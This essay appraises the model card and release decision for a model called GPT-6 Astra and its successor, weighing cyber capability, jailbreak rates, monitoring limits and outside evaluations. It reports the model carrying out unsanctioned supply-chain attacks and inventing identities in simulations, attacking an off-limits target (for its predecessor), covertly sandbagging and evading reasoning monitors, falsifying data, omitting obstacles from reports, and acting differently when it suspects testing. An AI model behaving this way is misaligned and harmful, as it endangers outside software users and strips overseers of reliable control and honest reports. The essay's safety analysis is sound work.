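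Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI or Anthropic first announced five of the nine cases, including all three favourable ones. Outsiders revealed the other four, all of which were failures or disputes. OpenAI also supplied the figures for the cost of its pauses, the explanation for why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the count of incidents.

The record also makes companies that disclose more look worse than those that disclose less. To use invented numbers, if two developers each lost control of their agents 80 times in a year, and one published 27 of the cases and the other published four, the first would appear almost seven times as careless. OpenAI and Anthropic account for every row of the table, partly because they publish frameworks precise enough for a breach to be identified, investigate their own agents, and have employees who talk to the press. Google, Meta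 and xAI may have done better, or there may be less to compare their conduct with.

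## A worked judgement: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for trying the whole method, because OpenAI published a detailed card for it and outsiders kept testing the model after its release. Hindsight makes it easier to notice warnings in the card that looked minor at the time, so it is fairer to judge the release first on what OpenAI had published by September 3, 2026.

### What a reader could know on release day

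Some cybersecurity customers got Astra on September 3. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that other paying customers were to follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that OpenAI expected the wider rollout to take days. OpenAI planned to open access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work more slowly, first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for verified defenders.

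On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, a possibility it had been unable to rule out in August. It said it believed its safeguards met the Preparedness Framework's standard for release.

OpenAI has edited the card since then, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) preserves the card's seven main claims as first worded. The claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not yet include a warning about evaluation awareness. Readers on release day probably had the most awkward outside result, which came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The change log lists no edit to that result, and the security company Socket covered it within days in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

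### The release argument

OpenAI never sets out its case in one place, but it amounts to this:

1. Astra is good enough at hacking to need OpenAI's strictest safeguards. (Supported)
2. It is below the Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for speeding up AI research. (Partly supported)
3. The safeguards will stop people from using Astra for severe attacks. (Partly supported)
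4. Astra rarely oversteps its authority on its own, and does so less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. (Partly supported)
5. When it does overstep, monitoring will catch the serious cases in time. (Partly supported)
6. **So** the remaining risk is low enough for release. (Taken on trust)

**Hacking ability.** Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. It succeeded in 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and in another 12 hours against the official release.

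Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is evidence against the Critical rating. But OpenAI took on more duties by accepting the rating, so there is little reason to suspect the company of exaggerating.

**The other dangers.** On four tests related to designing new biological threats, Astra scored below the benchmark OpenAI had stated for each. These scores are good evidence of limited ability only if readers can assume Astra was trying. In another chapter, OpenAI reports telling Astra to do badly on a set of dangerous-knowledge questions and to hide this. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

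Nothing in the card shows that Astra held back on the biology tests. Oddly, though, Astra scored zero on a protein test where Sol scored 7.6%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI is retiring that test because of design flaws.

The evidence on AI research is thinner. Astra scored 78% on finding and fixing real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in the text, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed it by one point or 20.

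**Misuse.** Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a software flaw with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Restricting access therefore greatly reduces how often Astra helps people who ask plainly.

People who try to trick the model are harder to guard against. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models. The 8.5% that worked matter more than the improvement, because an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that success rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

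Those figures are for the model alone. The system customers use also has classifiers and account checks, and four outside firms attacked that whole system without finding a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it says it has added mitigations. This is good evidence, but OpenAI doesn't name the four firms or say how many attempts they made, so readers can't tell how much their failure proves.

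**Overstepping.** OpenAI tested whether its models would cause unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, while using workplace software. The rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra without the default instructions that tell a model when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Customers would therefore see a reduction of about 60%, which is still large, rather than 80%.

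OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Such a large difference in detection rates seems unlikely, because a model that deletes data or disables a monitor leaves other traces. Still, the real difference in misbehaviour may be smaller than the counts suggest.

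Some tests avoid this problem by checking what the model did. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Two outside evaluators gave readers reasons for doubt. AISI simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and performed malicious actions. It did this in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Across the tests, its malicious actions included trying to slip harmful code into other people's software and inventing identities to win developers' trust. AISI didn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had affected its behaviour, and was still testing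 this when OpenAI published the card.

Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and up to half of the model's samples contained mentions of being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI admitted prominently that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to AISI, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read.

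Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better. They caught every attack that OpenAI ordered Astra to make on the planted targets, and nearly all the sabotage in another test. The system OpenAI actually uses was less reliable, because it sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. It also runs while the model is working, so Astra can do harm before the monitor steps in. On some requests from outside developers, it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the model.

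OpenAI says it relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour, with monitoring as a second layer. This reasoning is partly circular, because OpenAI accepts weaker monitoring on the grounds that Astra behaves better, yet some of the evidence for that better behaviour comes from monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report that OpenAI summarises in the card but hasn't published, partly because the details could help attackers. OpenAI gives no rating for the remaining risk and doesn't weigh it against the benefits of release. Outsiders can check many of the premises behind the decision, but they have to trust OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

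### What came later

On September 28, UK AISI published a fuller report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.) With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

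OpenAI described the behaviour at some length in the card, so a careful reader would have expected it. The higher rate would have been a surprise, though the two figures may come from different setups. OpenAI also did not give AISI's figure for Sol, and the comparison with Sol contradicts OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, at least for this kind of task.

Part of the gap may be due to skill. AISI counted completed attacks, and a model that is worse at hacking completes fewer of them even if it tries just as often. But a completed attack does the victim the same harm whether or not skill explains the gap.

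OpenAI's planted-target test and AISI's simulation rank the two models in opposite orders, although both give a model a hacking exercise that it struggles to solve honestly. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's. OpenAI based its test on the attack on Hugging Face, and says it did not train Astra on that specific situation but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Perhaps Astra learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone, but not the rest of the internet.

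The other later finding, from November, is that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. This is serious if Astra held back on purpose, because OpenAI needs its models' help to make their successors safe. If Astra lacked the skill, the finding doesn't affect the card's claims about Astra's behaviour.

On that second reading, the card had missed the behaviour but warned of the ability. AISI had found no sabotage in its own test of safety research. But OpenAI had shown that Astra could underperform covertly when told to, and Apollo had found a small unprompted case. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in some follow-up questions it repeated the false claims. (Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so this was also a great improvement.)

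### Whether the next card closed the gaps

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that it was available at once to subscribers on several paid plans and to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the developers' price for using the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on thezvi, quotes OpenAI's main findings, which bear on five of the gaps:

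| Question left open in September | What OpenAI reported in November | Did that close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Can monitors rely on the model's written reasoning? | GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitors in some tests | No, it widened |
| Do the tests show how the model acts when it suspects nothing? | It showed more signs of evaluation awareness | No, it widened |
| Does it stay within its authority and report honestly? | It scored about the same on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports | No |
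| Do its refusals withstand jailbreaks? | Resistance had fallen, so OpenAI adjusted the refusals for high-risk requests | Partly |
| How near is it to High for speeding up AI research? | It meets the High threshold | Yes, because OpenAI conceded the point |

OpenAI was frank about the declines, and Zvi Mowshowitz gives it credit for that. But he thinks the similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

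OpenAI wrote in September that it would not accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour carries over to new situations. GPT-6.2 Astra became harder to monitor in some respects, and OpenAI released it. Because OpenAI didn't say what the limit was, outsiders can't tell whether the company is still well within that limit, close to it, or past it with a good reason.

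### Verdict on the card

The GPT-6 Astra card is good. OpenAI listed the loss of monitorability among its main findings, published the outside results that weakened its case, and explained why some of its own comparisons were unfair. A large part of a card's purpose is to help readers predict problems, and someone who read the whole card on September 3 could have predicted most of what went wrong later.

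The strongest objection is that hardly anyone reads a whole card. OpenAI's seven main claims included "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" but didn't mention AISI's result of 60 runs in 499, which appeared far down in a long chapter. A customer who read only the summary would have misunderstood how Astra behaves on hard security tasks. Some of the most useful warnings about the alignment tests also came on September 9, after the rollout had begun.

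That objection is right about the summary, which OpenAI could have fixed with one sentence. The objection doesn't outweigh the rest, because the critics who used the result against OpenAI found it in OpenAI's own document. The card is weaker as a justification because it omits the threshold for AI research, the limit on monitorability and a rating for the remaining risk, and a reader needs all three to check the final step of the argument.

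### Verdict on the release

OpenAI's decision was reasonable for ordinary office work and programming, and premature for hard security work.

Ordinary users had the classifiers on, and Astra did better than Sol on nearly every test that resembled their work. If OpenAI had held Astra back, those users would have kept using Sol, which was easier to monitor but more likely to ignore restrictions. OpenAI can also withdraw Astra if something goes wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, but the added caution justified that drawback.

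Security work is different because staged access addresses only one of its two dangers. Vetting customers keeps out people who want to attack someone, but it doesn't stop a model from attacking outsiders on its own while helping an honest customer. The first people to get Astra were cybersecurity customers, whose work is the closest to AISI's simulation. They did have the full production safeguards, which AISI's later test lacked, but OpenAI knew about the 60 runs and that AISI was still investigating them. Delaying this group's access by a few weeks would have let OpenAI see the comparison with Sol first. OpenAI could also have required customers, as a condition of access, to explicitly rule out the internet in their instructions, since such instructions had cut the rate in AISI's test from 12% to 0.4%.

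The best argument against calling this part premature is that attackers will soon get similar abilities from another model, and each week of delay leaves flaws unrepaired that Astra could have found. The group of testers was also small, and OpenAI was monitoring what the model did. These are good reasons to give defenders early access, but they don't explain why OpenAI couldn't wait for AISI to finish first.

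The best argument against the rest of the release is about scale. Astra's rate of serious flags in the replayed programming tasks was only 0.063%, but that is about 630 per million tasks. Most would be minor compared with a catastrophe. However, a model that can break into well-protected systems could cause one by going badly wrong just once, and OpenAI had just reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Someone who gives that danger more weight than the benefits to millions of users could read the same card and conclude that OpenAI should have delayed the release for everyone.
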